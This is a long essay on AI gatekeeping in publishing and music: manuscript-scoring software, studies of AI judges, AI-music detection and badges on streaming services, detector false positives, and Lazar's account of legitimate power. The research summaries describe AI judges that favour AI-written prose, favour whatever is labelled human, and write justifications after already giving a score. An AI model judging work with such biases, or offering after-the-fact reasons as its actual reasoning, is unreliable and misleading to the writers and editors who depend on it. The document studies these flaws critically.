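When a first novel arrives at a publisher, nobody has reviewed, rated or bought it, so a language model has no earlier opinions to repeat. Software has to work from the text alone, as Faber's reader did with Golding's typescript. Several companies now sell tools for scoring unsolicited manuscripts, which publishers call the slush pile.

### On sale and in use

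Trilogy, which makes software for publishers, sells a tool called Manuscript AI that gives a manuscript four scores within minutes, according to Publishers Weekly. Sales Potential compares the text with the genre's bestsellers of the past 20 years and their sales figures. Predicted Rating estimates how many stars readers would give the book, based on the Amazon and Goodreads ratings of published books. Genre Fit checks whether the book matches its stated genre, and would flag a romance in which the love interest doesn't appear until 60 per cent of the way through. Style Fit compares features such as sentence structure, dialogue and pace with those of successful books in the genre. An overall score out of 100 helps editors decide what to read first.

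The program's explanatory text recommends "a human touch" and warns against relying on the scores alone. That is good advice, but the program's main selling point, speed, makes it hard to follow. Trilogy's managing director, Alex Dare, says that an editor gets through a couple of manuscripts a day and that the program does the same job in a couple of minutes. A publisher that buys it to save time is unlikely to spend that time rereading manuscripts with low scores, so editors will mainly read those with high scores.

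Trilogy has competitors. The Bookseller reported that at the Frankfurt Book Fair, the Berlin company MyPoolitzer demonstrated a submissions system that rates manuscripts on the same four qualities. Publishers Weekly reported that a Finnish company has begun testing another tool, BookID. Film studios bought forecasting software earlier. In 2020, Warner Bros. agreed to use a system from the Los Angeles company Cinelytic. It predicts a film's earnings from details such as its cast and budget, so it assesses the investment more than the script.

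The users of the manuscript tools are harder to identify. Trilogy says its customers are mainly medium and large publishers, but Publishers Weekly names none of them. The industry reporter Jane Friedman, in *AI & the Slush Pile*, found much experimentation but no implementation yet. In 2024 the British publisher Angry Robot invited science fiction and fantasy writers to submit novels without an agent, and said a program called Storywise would help sort them. Writers protested, and the publisher dropped the program within five hours, according to Moher's *Angry Robot and Angry Writers*. Even under this plan, Storywise would only have sent each book to a suitable editor and flagged those of the wrong length or genre. It would not have judged quality, and staff would still have opened every book.

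Informal use may be more common. The Authors Guild (2026) expressed concern about reports that publishing staff were uploading manuscripts to public chatbots, without permission, to get summaries, assessments and marketing copy. According to AI Humanist's *Please understand whatever you feed to AI you publish in AI*, the literary agent Gordon Wise told The Bookseller that editors seemed to have widely adopted the practice to "read" books quickly. The Guild drafted a contract clause forbidding such uploads without the author's consent. Friedman, in *Authors Guild Adds a New AI Clause to Their Model Contract*, reported not yet having heard whether any writer had persuaded a publisher to accept it.

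The Guild's main worries are copyright and privacy, but a chatbot's summary of a novel also affects how an editor judges it. An editor who reads only the summary will learn the plot without experiencing the prose. What the summary includes may determine whether the editor rejects the book, even though nobody asked the chatbot to make that decision.

### How software arrives at a score

The simplest method is to give a language model a text and a set of criteria and ask for a score. Researchers call a model used this way an AI judge. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.3 as a judge. They told it to be objective, defined a single quality such as originality, and asked for a whole number from 1 to 5, where 5 meant clear and strong evidence and 3 meant mixed evidence. When they asked for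 all eleven qualities at once, the scores were too closely correlated, so they asked for each one separately, without giving the model a record of the others.

The prompt also asked for a justification of up to 30 words and a supporting excerpt, but the required format put the score first. Because a language model writes its answer in order, Llama produced the score before it had written any reasons. It then wrote the justification to go with that score, though the justification may read like an account of how Llama reached it.

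Another method is to train a program on readers' ratings of published books. Software converts each book into a list of measurements, and training adjusts the importance of each measurement until the program predicts the ratings well. The program then applies the same formula to a new manuscript. Like a streaming service's records, the ratings have a gap. They cover only books that publishers chose to publish and readers chose to read, so they give no direct evidence of how readers would have received the rejected ones.

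Tools can also measure how closely a manuscript resembles past successes. Suppose bestselling thrillers average 12 words a sentence, with a standard deviation of 3. A simple formula for fit is 100 × e^(−z²/2), where z is the manuscript's distance from that average in standard deviations. A thriller averaging 13 words scores 95, one averaging 18 scores 14, and one averaging 24 scores almost nothing. Trilogy's formula may be quite different, but any measure of resemblance has to lower the score of a manuscript that differs from past successes, and it lowers it by the same amount whether the long sentences are clumsy or superb.

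A manuscript's resemblance to bestsellers may not predict its sales. If nine in ten bestselling thrillers have short sentences, and so do nine in ten thrillers that flopped, then a publisher can't use short sentences to predict whether a new thriller will sell. A tool needs data on failures to learn the difference, but the largest group of failures, unpublished manuscripts, has no sales figures.

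Cathryn Summerhayes, an agent who represents the experimental novelist Rebecca Watson, told The Bookseller that Watson's work probably wouldn't make sense to a machine. She feared that software would pick out only the obvious. Another agent, Laetitia Rutherford, thought such analysis would be more relevant to genre fiction. The tools are reasonable to use there, since many people who buy a romance want the love interest to appear early, and an author may be glad to know that theirs appears late. They are harder to defend when a book breaks a convention on purpose, because the formula doesn't account for the author's intent.

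Separate scores at least let an editor see what kind of oddity lowered a manuscript's rating, which an overall score out of 100 does not show. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) recommend better measures of individual narrative attributes rather than one general benchmark for "narrative quality".

### Two hundred stories and one AI judge

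Tutone and his co-authors tested whether an AI judge agrees with human readers. They took 100 stories at random from a collection that Reddit users had written in response to prompts. They gave 100 other prompts from the collection to five models released in 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model wrote 20 stories. Llama and a mixed group of 115 people rated the stories for the eleven qualities without being told who had written each one.

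| Quality (scored 1 to 5) | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | AI judge, human stories | AI judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The readers rated the two groups of stories about equally. They gave the AI stories slightly higher averages for ten of the eleven qualities, but only the differences in elaboration and authenticity were statistically significant. The AI judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven. It gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, so its creativity scores can't be used to choose among them.

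Researchers call this pattern self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so here the preference is for AI prose in general. Its size also depended on the quality being rated. On overall creativity, the judge's gap of 0.10 points was no bigger than the readers' 0.11, partly because the judge gave nearly every story top marks. The difference was clearest in novelty, where the judge put the AI stories ahead by 0.70 points, compared with 0.15 for the readers.

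One possible explanation involves perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a model to predict. Llama tended to give lower scores to stories that were harder for it to predict, even for originality and surprise. AI-written prose is probably easier for models to predict than human prose, so a judge of this kind would tend to favour it. Human readers also preferred predictable text, but only slightly.

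The AI judge did little better at ranking the human stories among themselves. Tutone and colleagues measured its agreement with readers using Kendall's correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. For creativity the correlation was 0.23, which means that, ignoring ties, the AI judge and the readers agreed on about 61.5% of pairs. For surprise it was 0.01, which is no better than chance.

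The highest correlation a judge could achieve here is below 1, because each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average and readers disagree. Suppose that any two readers' ratings correlate at 0.3. A standard formula then gives the average of 2.2 ratings a reliability of (2.2 × 0.3)/(1 + 1.2 × 0.3), or 0.49. Even a judge that predicted the typical reader's rating perfectly would correlate with those averages at only 0.7 (the square root of 0.49), or about 0.5 on Kendall's measure. Against that ceiling, 0.23 is mediocre, but the result for surprise is still very poor.

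The comparison between human and AI stories has problems too. Nine in ten readers were native Italian speakers, and everyone could choose to read the stories in Italian. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human ones, so some readers may have been rating human plots in AI prose, which could have narrowed the gap they saw between the human and AI stories. Llama 3.3 also dates from 2024 and is much weaker than today's leading models. Tutone and colleagues note that leading commercial models often agree slightly more with people about creative work, but they lacked the computing resources to test whether those models share the bias.

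### What a byline does to a score

In a second experiment, AI judges showed no preference for AI prose when the passages had no labels, but they strongly favoured whichever passage was labelled as human. *The human-authorship halo* used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells a trivial incident on a bus in ninety-nine ways. The researchers chose thirty of these, in Barbara Wright's English translation, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of two passages better matched a given style, such as "Cockney" or "Dream".

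People chose GPT-4's version 55.3 per cent of the time without labels, 47.8 per cent with correct labels and 61.5 per cent with swapped labels. For the AI models, the figures were 49.4, 29.8 and 64.1 per cent. GPT-4's version was therefore chosen more often with swapped labels than with correct ones, by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the models.

Queneau's fame probably doesn't explain this effect, even though the original label named him. The effect was of similar size when the labels read "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they compared "an award-winning AI" with "a human". It also appeared, at 25.8 points, when 14 models judged passages written by all 14. Evaluators praised a feature under one label and criticised it under the other. The researchers suggest that models acquired a human prejudice against machine-made art from their training.

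The unlabelled result is hard to reconcile with Llama's preference for AI stories, though differences between the tasks may explain this. Queneau's writing is harder to outdo than a Reddit user's, and judging whether a text matches a style is a narrower task than judging its literary merit. A forced choice also prevents a judge from giving everything a 5. Whatever the reason, AI judges do not always prefer AI prose, so a publisher would have to test its own tool on the kind of writing it receives.

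Because of the label effect, a scoring tool that can see whether writers disclosed their use of AI may reward those who lie. In these experiments, an AI passage won three contests in ten when it was labeled correctly and more than six in ten when it was labeled falsely. Publishers that ask for disclosure could send the form to a person and give the tool only the text.

### Readers who want different things

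Whether an AI judge agrees with human readers depends on which readers are asked. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Business students in one collection preferred the AI texts 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for literature students in another and 13.1 per cent for critics comparing GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron. The lowest figure, 2.2 per cent, came from a panel of writing professors, agents and authors.

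To find out what each reader valued, the researchers measured 17 features of every text, such as sentence length, variety of themes and changes in emotional tone. They trained a program for each reader to predict that reader's choices from these features, then grouped readers whose programs relied on similar ones. This produced two groups, although the software had no data on who was an expert. Most lay readers fell into a group whose choices depended on readability and rich, complex sentences. Most experts fell into the other, where thematic development, rhetorical variety and emotional range mattered more.

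The groups read different stories, however. The business students compared a small model's stories with those of average writers, while the expert panel compared older chatbots' stories with ones from the New Yorker. Some of the drop from 57.6 to 2.2 per cent must therefore come from better human competition rather than more demanding readers. But Marco and colleagues also cite an experiment in which ordinary readers preferred AI poems to those of canonical poets, including Shakespeare, so stronger competition cannot explain the whole drop.

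The 2.2 per cent figure comes from a 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, who adapted the Torrance tests of human creativity, which date from 1966, into 14 yes-or-no questions about a story. Experts applied them to 12 New Yorker stories and to 36 that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had written from the same plots. The human stories passed far more of the tests. The 2025 models in Tutone's experiment did much better, and a mixed group of readers judged them at least equal to the Reddit writers, so the 2024 result is not a reliable description of what AI can write today. But the Reddit writers set a lower standard than the New Yorker, and the readers were not a panel of critics, so the two studies cannot show how much of the gap has closed.

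Because readers disagree, a company building a scoring tool makes an editorial choice when it decides whose judgments the tool will predict. A tool that predicts Goodreads ratings would rank the same unsolicited manuscripts differently from one trained on the verdicts of writing professors, even if both worked as designed. A publisher of commercial thrillers may reasonably want the first and a poetry press the second, and both would need to know whose judgments their tool predicts.

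### Compared with a tired editor

Defenders of these tools can fairly object that, without them, a thoughtful expert seldom has time to read new work. Angry Robot had fallen so far behind with earlier open submissions that it told writers to treat a long silence as a rejection. *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, stopped accepting stories from anyone, including human writers, in February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, estimated that 400 of the 1,100 stories he had received that month were machine-made.

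Editors also use shortcuts much like the software's. *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI* (Dorn, 2026) describes overworked editors who sometimes skip steps and who think in terms of "comps", the successful books that a new one resembles. Some agents and editors list the plot devices they want in advance. In 2025 a British imprint of the publisher Hachette bought *Shy Girl*, a self-published horror novel, directly from its author after it had topped Amazon's horror chart. A second Hachette imprint planned an American edition. Hachette withdrew the book in 2026 after readers accused the author of using AI. Editors at both imprints had let the book through even though it used the word "sharp" more than 180 times.

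An editor who relies on comps does by hand roughly what a style score does by formula. But editors can ignore the comparison when a book excites them, and different editors are excited by different books. Monteith overruled a professional reader because he was enthusiastic about the book himself. A scoring tool applies the same standard to every manuscript, which is fairer to writers whose work would otherwise have gone to a bored reader but harder on those whose work doesn't fit the standard.

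Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts and has time to read 100. Ten deserve publication, eight of them conventional and two very strange. If editors read 100 at random, they will find one of the ten on average. Suppose instead that a tool ranks the manuscripts, and its top 100 includes four of the good conventional books but neither of the strange ones. The publisher has reason to be pleased, because it finds four times as many good books, but each strange book's chance of being read has dropped from one in ten to zero.

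The publisher could restore some of that chance, much as streaming services try out new songs. If editors read the top 80 manuscripts and picked another 20 at random from the remaining 920, each strange book would have about one chance in 46 of being read. That is still much lower than before, and the editors would have to skip 20 manuscripts with good scores. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much better than chance the tool is, and the publisher cannot learn that by looking only at the manuscripts the tool recommends.

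### A fair test

A publisher could test whether AI can judge new work by having it score every manuscript on arrival, locking the scores away and letting editors work as usual. Several years later, researchers would compare the scores with the books' sales, reviews and prizes, and check whether people were still reading them. They would include manuscripts that other firms had published. The scores have to stay hidden because an editor who sees a high score may fight harder for the book and spend more on promoting it, which would help the prediction come true. The software also has to score the books before publication, because a model tested on an older novel may have been trained on its reviews.

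The test would need many manuscripts. According to Dare, 94 to 97 per cent of manuscripts are never published. At 95 per cent, 1,000 submissions would yield about 50 published books, of which one or two might win a prize. The other 950 would count as failures even if some were excellent, so a tool could do well by reproducing publishers' prejudices.

To get round this, researchers could pay several experts to read a random sample of manuscripts in full, including rejected ones, without knowing the authors' names or the tool's scores. They could then check whether the tool predicts an expert's opinion as well as another expert does. They should test the publisher's usual first reader, working at the usual speed, in the same way. A tool that falls well short of a careful expert might still do better than a tired reader skimming ten pages. That would be a good reason to use it to decide what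 to read first, but a much weaker reason to let it reject anything. Researchers should also report results separately for the books the experts found most unusual, because there are too few of these to affect the average much.

Even later recognition is an imperfect measure, because it goes to the edited book, not the manuscript that the tool scored. *Lord of the Flies* became a classic only after Golding cut and rewrote it. Faber's reader may have been partly right about the typescript, but Monteith saw what it could become. A test based only on first drafts would not measure that ability in an editor or a machine.

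## Who decides whether a work counts as human-made?

Some software is designed to estimate how good a manuscript is, and some to detect whether a person made a work. A work labeled as AI-generated can be rejected before anyone considers its quality.

In August 2026 the Jamaican dancehall singer Papa Michigan released his album *So Many Roads* without the song "Who Can Be Against Me". TuneCore, which delivers recordings to streaming services, had found signs of generative AI in the song and refused to distribute the album with it. Michigan said he had not used AI at any stage, and showed his followers the studio and the musicians who had played on the recording. He appealed and asked for a human reviewer, but took the song off the album, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026).

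TuneCore objected to the song's origin, not its quality. Origin has become a separate test of whether a work reaches the public, and several kinds of gatekeeper now apply it. A distributor can refuse a recording, a streaming service can stop recommending it, and a publisher can cancel a book, as Hachette did with *Shy Girl* after readers accused its author of using AI.

### A badge for the face

In August 2026 Spotify announced its best-known rule on origin, an "AI Persona" badge for artists whose public identity is a realistic, AI-generated human being. The company looks at the name and images on an artist's profile, including album covers that depict the artist, and not at how the artist made the music. According to Spotify's *AI Persona Badging*, a badged artist's music may be entirely human-made, entirely AI-generated or a mixture.

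Hypebot's *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026) reports that stage names and characters that do not look like real people are exempt from the badge. A songwriter who plays every instrument but hides behind an invented photorealistic face should therefore get the badge, while someone who generates every note with software and uses a cartoon robot as a profile picture should not. Spotify's separate "AI credits" describe how a song was made, but artists choose whether to fill them in.

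Artists could declare themselves AI Personas from the day of the announcement, and listeners began to see badges in mid-September. Spotify's review team also examines profiles, starting with artists whose audience exceeds an unpublished threshold. Music Gateway, a music services company, says the reviewers use AI tools. Spotify also promised to let listeners report profiles they suspect. Tapping a badge shows whether the artist declared it ("AI Persona") or Spotify decided it ("Likely AI Persona").

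The badge has the same main effect in both cases. Spotify leaves the artist's music out of its editors' playlists and automated recommendations unless a listener has shown a deliberate interest, for instance by following an AI Persona. The wording leaves it unclear whether following one such artist makes others eligible too. Listeners can still search for the music and play it, but many artists get most of their streams from recommendations, according to Hypebot. A new artist with a badge therefore has to find followers elsewhere first.

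When Spotify labels an artist, it notifies them, and they can confirm the badge or appeal. If the artist does nothing, the badge stays. Spotify decides appeals against its own labels, and its decision is final apart from any rights the law may provide. It may review a profile again when the artist changes the name, picture or biography.

These rules give artists little reason to be candid. An artist who admits to being an AI Persona loses recommendations immediately, while one who stays quiet loses them only if Spotify notices. Admitting it spares the artist only the word "Likely" in the label. Artists seem better off replacing the realistic face with a drawing, though Spotify might object if the change were obviously meant to evade the rules.

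A second badge, "Verified by Spotify", marks artists whom the company has judged to be real people, and AI Personas cannot have it. Spotify had verified 300,000 artists by October 2026, according to *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026). The company said in August that verified artists made up more than 99 per cent of those listeners actively searched for, and that most were independent. That coverage is impressive, but musicians whom few people search for may wait a long time for verification, as the technology site Gadget Hacks points out. Listeners may also take a missing badge as a sign that something is wrong, though Spotify says it is not.

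### What the fifty million were

In October 2026 Spotify said that it had labelled thousands of artist profiles as AI Personas, kept more than 50 million tracks out of recommendations and removed more than 75 million from the service. The two track figures cover what the company calls slop and spam. This includes a good deal of AI-generated music, but also tricks that need no AI, such as uploading duplicates or artificially short tracks, so neither figure is a count of AI songs.

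The dates are also uncertain. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) gives the 50 million as a total for the year so far, while *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) gives it for the past twelve months. The 75 million may not be new, because Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reported the same figure when Spotify announced its first AI policies in September 2025.

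To identify slop and spam, Spotify combines listeners' reactions, upload patterns, the information attached to each track and the results of several outside AI detectors. It concedes that AI detection "has limitations", in a statement quoted in Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). Combining signals makes sense because a song that one detector flags by mistake may look normal by the other measures. But Spotify also defends the policy by reporting that the tracks listeners skipped or ignored were consistently ones it had identified as slop or spam. If Spotify uses skipping to identify those tracks, some of this overlap is a result of its own method.

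Neither accounts of the October update nor Spotify's guidance to artists includes figures for appeals, successful appeals or real people labelled as AI Personas, so the error rate is unknown. Even a count of successful appeals would understate the number of errors, because some artists will give up, as Papa Michigan did when he released his album without the song.

### Deezer's half of the uploads

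The French streaming service Deezer examines the recording instead of the artist's picture, using its own software to detect fully AI-generated tracks. It labels these tracks and leaves them out of recommendations. In July 2026 Deezer said it received about 90,000 of them a day, and that they had made up more than half of new uploads at the peak in June. They accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, mostly generated by bots to collect royalties, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026).

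If 85 per cent of all those streams were fake, genuine listening to AI music would make up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of everything played on Deezer. Listeners may not want AI music, but this small share doesn't show that, because Deezer had already stopped recommending the tracks it detected. Most human musicians would also have tiny audiences without recommendations. The fraud figure is better evidence for Deezer's policy, since it suggests that much of this music was never meant for listeners.

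In October Deezer announced a filter, due by the end of 2026, for people who want to avoid AI music completely. Houghton's comparison of the services shows how much a song's treatment depends on which one carries it.

| Service | What it examines | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify, AI Persona badge | The artist's name and images | A badge, and no recommendations unless the listener has shown an interest |
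| Spotify, slop and spam rules | Listeners' reactions, upload patterns, track information and detector results | No recommendations, or removal for serious or repeated violations |
| Deezer | The recording | A label, no recommendations and a filter for listeners |
| Tidal | The recording | A label and no royalties |
| Apple Music and Amazon Music | Information and proof of consent supplied before release | The track may not enter the catalogue |

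An AI-generated song with a cartoon on its cover would therefore get a label on Deezer but no AI Persona badge on Spotify. A song that a person wrote and recorded, but released under an invented photorealistic face, would get the badge on Spotify but no label on Deezer. Both services could follow their own rules and still give listeners opposite impressions of which song a person made.

### How a small error rate accuses many people

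Deezer's method depends on its detector, and detectors do not observe how a track was made. They learn statistical differences between recordings that their developers know to be human or AI-generated, then calculate the probability that a new track is AI-generated. Each platform sets its own threshold for labelling a track or sending it for review, as the distributor iMusician explains. Since many human producers use the same digital tools and effects, a human recording can easily have features that the software associates with AI.

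404 Media reports that SlopTracker, a website run by outsiders who track AI music on Spotify, rated a named artist's song 95 per cent likely to have come from the music generator Suno. Such a score is easy to misread. The share of songs with that score that are human-made depends on how common AI music is among the songs tested, so it need not be 5 per cent.

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of AI works and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. A streaming service uses it on 10,000 uploads, half of them AI-generated. It flags 4,750 AI tracks and 50 human ones, so about 1 per cent of the flagged tracks are human-made. A literary prize uses the same detector on 10,000 stories, 200 of them written by AI. It flags 190 AI stories and 98 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged stories (98 of 288) were written by people.

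If p is the share of AI works in the pool, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of human works it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged works that are human-made is (1 − p)f ÷ [(1 − p)f + ps]. When p is small, this share can be large even if f is small. A prize that receives few AI entries therefore has more reason to distrust a positive result than a streaming service that receives many, even if both use the same detector.

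The service has a different problem, which is volume. If 90,000 human-made tracks arrived each day, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would mean 900 wrongly flagged songs a day, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 90.

Checking a work with a second detector may not prevent a false positive, because the two detectors may well share a weakness. If their errors were independent and each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human works, both would flag the same human work only once in 10,000. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) cites a trade publication's report that electronic music, including tracks from the 1980s, draws the most false positives. Evon Mullings, who runs the Jamaica Music Society, told the Jamaica Gleaner that drums locked exactly to the beat and heavily processed vocals can mislead the software. Every detector on the market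 might therefore wrongly flag a 1984 synth-pop single with these features.

These reports show that music detectors make mistakes, but none gives an error rate. There is better evidence on text detectors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors attributed 61 per cent of the essays to AI, though they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of the time relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words, which are easier to predict. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false-positive rate fell to about 12 per cent.

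Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared several in 2025 and found that the best, a commercial program called Pangram, made almost no errors on longer passages. The 61 per cent figure is out of date for good detectors, but it still shows that an average can hide a bad result for one group. A detector that makes few errors on mainstream American prose may make more on fiction in Nigerian English or Trinidadian Creole.

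Suppose the prize's detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human-written stories in a regional variety of English, instead of 1 per cent. If AI wrote 20 of 1,000 such stories, and the detector flags 19 of those, it also flags 49 of the 980 that people wrote. Nearly three quarters of the flagged stories are then human-written. An international prize that wants entries from writers outside Britain and America should find out how often a detector wrongly flags stories in their varieties of English before buying it.

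### Session files and press cuttings

Once a detector flags a song, the musician usually has to prove the software wrong. Ditto Music's *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?* lists the evidence this British-based distributor wants. Evidence about the recording can include session files from the studio software, rough demos, separate instrumental tracks or film of the musician at work. Ditto also asks for evidence about the musician, including social media accounts with a long history, live performance footage, and published interviews or press coverage. It promises to review the evidence within seven days.

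Session files are reasonable evidence that a person made a song. Press coverage is much odder evidence, because it doesn't show how the artist made the song, and an established artist can use AI as easily as a beginner. Asking for it also brings back an obstacle that streaming seemed to have removed. A beginner may have no press coverage, as Golding had none when he sent out his typescript in 1953, and may now need an interview to prove that she is a real person.

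Established musicians can also face doubts about whether their work is human-made. When the American metalcore band Zao prepared to release an EP in April 2026, TuneCore questioned whether the band had used generative AI, although Zao had worked with the distributor for more than ten years. According to 凤凰网, the musicians could not at first reach a person who could explain the decision. Zao made its recording sessions public.

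Some musicians learn that their song was flagged as AI-generated only after it has been removed. The independent artist JKLN said that she wrote, produced, recorded and mixed "I Need U" herself. Wieduwilt reports in *Real artist's song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music* that Ditto flagged the song as AI-generated and withdrew it from Apple Music, TikTok and other services, though it remained on Spotify. No outside examination of the recording has confirmed JKLN's account. Papa Michigan's account calls for the same caution, even though he has witnesses.

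Distributors have strong reasons to be suspicious. Mullings says the big streaming services press them to screen music before delivering it, and Universal Music Group sued the distributor DistroKid in September 2026 over recordings that it said infringed copyright and over low-quality AI music. DistroKid denies the allegations. A distributor may be sued if it lets through an AI track, but if it rejects a human one, it faces a complaint from somebody with little money. A distributor that is only protecting itself will set the threshold for rejecting a track too low.

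But songs also disappear for reasons other than detector errors. Several musicians complained in October that DistroKid had removed their work without warning. 中央社's *真人寫的歌也被下架？* (2026), an article distributed by Taiwan's Central News Agency, stresses that there was no evidence of AI detection errors in those cases. DistroKid had acted on Universal's complaints, and some of the disputes concerned samples and cover versions.

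Suspicion can also spread without software. Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than thirty years' experience, asked 210 strangers what they thought of his new version of a song he first released in 2010. About a tenth of the responses mentioned AI. Some people doubted that he had written the song, and no appeals process can help him with such doubts.

### Stories, drafts and timestamps

Literary prizes had similar problems in 2026. A detector result cast doubt on a story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and a review of drafts and timestamps followed. There were also disputes about possible AI use in a Harper's Bazaar story and at the Caine Prize, which honours short fiction by African writers. A detector result can be grounds for an accusation, but the example of the 10,000 stories shows why a prize should not treat it as proof.

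Drafts are better evidence than a score because they bear on how the particular story was written. A file history that shows a story growing over six weeks, with false starts and abandoned paragraphs, is hard to explain if a chatbot produced the text in a minute. Yet a patient cheat could retype a generated story and add errors to correct later. An honest writer may have no file history to show because they wrote in longhand or saved each draft over the last. Missing records therefore prove very little, and a prize that treats them as an admission of cheating will punish honest writers for poor record-keeping.

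Checking only the winners would make the review affordable. But the organisers would then investigate a writer after the judges have read and admired the story, when an accusation attracts the most publicity. A writer who is cleared may still be known mainly for the accusation.

Prizes have long had rules about origin. Only citizens of Commonwealth countries can enter the Commonwealth prize, and few object. A rule that only people may enter is similar in principle but harder to enforce, because there is no equivalent of a passport to prove that somebody wrote a story without help from a machine. It is also harder to decide what the rule should forbid. Most people would exclude a story that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request, but it is less clear whether they would exclude one whose author asked the chatbot for a synonym, or for a translation from Yoruba.

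Japan's Hoshi Award, named after the science fiction writer Shinichi Hoshi, avoids much of this by accepting work made with AI. In 2016, 11 of its 1,450 entries involved AI. A team led by Hitoshi Matsubara at Future University Hakodate entered *The Day a Computer Writes a Novel*, which passed the first round of judging. People had done much of the work, including the plot. At a press conference, the novelist Satoshi Hase assessed the story itself, praising its structure but saying that its descriptions of characters were not yet good enough to win.

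The Hoshi approach still leaves some difficulties. A writer who spends a year on a story may have to compete with someone who generates a thousand and submits the best, so an open prize might need to limit entries. It would also need enough readers to handle the volume of submissions. *Clarkesworld* did not have enough when machine-made stories flooded in.

### Telling listeners and deciding for them

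One argument for labels is honesty, since many people care who is singing to them. Someone who follows a singer's account of her divorce has reason to feel cheated on learning that both the singer and the divorce were invented. Spotify says that listeners dislike finding out that a seemingly human artist is AI-generated. With a label, they know beforehand and can still enjoy the song.

Labels may also protect musicians' income. According to Tubefilter (2026), SlopTracker claims that 49 uploaders of AI music have taken about $2.5 million from real musicians. That figure presumably depends on what people would otherwise have played, which nobody can observe. Some might have chosen another AI track or nothing. But streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to plays, so fake plays of AI music do take money from everyone else. In the worst cases, uploaders also use a real musician's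 name. 404 Media earlier reported that a scammer had published AI-generated music on Spotify as the work of a musician who had died.

Fraud and impersonation, however, are wrong whoever makes the music, and a service can forbid them without asking whether a person wrote the song. The American payola law required disclosure and left the rest to listeners, whereas Spotify and Deezer label AI music and also withhold it from recommendations. Withholding it needs a separate defence, because the label already protects listeners who read it from being deceived.

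A service can defend favouring human-made music in its recommendations. Recommendations are scarce, AI tracks are cheap to make in any quantity, and giving every new upload a trial would exhaust listeners' patience with music that nobody had cared enough to check. A service may also decide to favour people who are trying to make a living from music, as Spotify says it has. Human editors have always had such preferences, and a radio station does nothing wrong by playing only local bands.

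The argument is strongest for mass uploads and weakest for a single careful work. Deezer treats a composer who spends three months making an album with AI tools, and labels it accurately, the same as someone who uploads 500 tracks in a morning, if the software classes both as fully AI-generated. Neither gets the trial audience that might have shown which one was worth hearing. Labels may also change what people think of the music, as they did for prose in the Queneau experiment. A service could test how much listeners lose from the exclusion by recommending a small random sample of labelled tracks to people who have not switched them off, and comparing how often they skip those tracks with how often they skip unlabelled music by equally obscure artists.

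## What would make an AI gatekeeper's power legitimate?

A composer might work carefully with AI tools and label her album honestly, only for Deezer to stop recommending it. She could object to the rule's purpose, because it treats her like a mass uploader. She could accept the purpose but object to the method, if she cannot find out how the software classified her music. Or she could accept both but question whether a French streaming company has the right to make this decision.

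In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) tests power over others by asking what its holders use it for, how they exercise it, and whether they have the right to hold it. Passing one test does not mean passing the rest. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about removing posts. He finds many of the board's rulings reasonable and its procedures careful, but he thinks it has no right to govern users, because the company alone gave it that role.

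Lazar applies his strictest standards for power to those who govern, which means setting a community's rules, applying them and enforcing them. A platform that blocks pirated films governs its users, while one that shows them targeted advertisements only influences them. Lazar counts critics and curators among the older kinds of intermediary, people who stand between others and affect how they deal with each other. Most critics only have influence, since a reviewer can hurt a novel's sales but cannot take it out of the shops. The Salon jury governed French painters, and a streaming service governs musicians when it enforces rules about which songs it will recommend. A chatbot that calls one film better than another is closer to a reviewer, though one with an enormous readership.

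In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, Lazar (2024) argues that a claim to help in reaching people is weaker than a claim against being silenced, and that platforms have a good deal of freedom in deciding whom to help. This partly supports the objection that a company wrongs nobody by withholding an audience, since no artist is entitled to one. But Lazar also thinks that people who have built an audience by following a platform's rules have a legitimate interest in keeping it. Zao's long history with TuneCore gave the band a strong claim to careful treatment.

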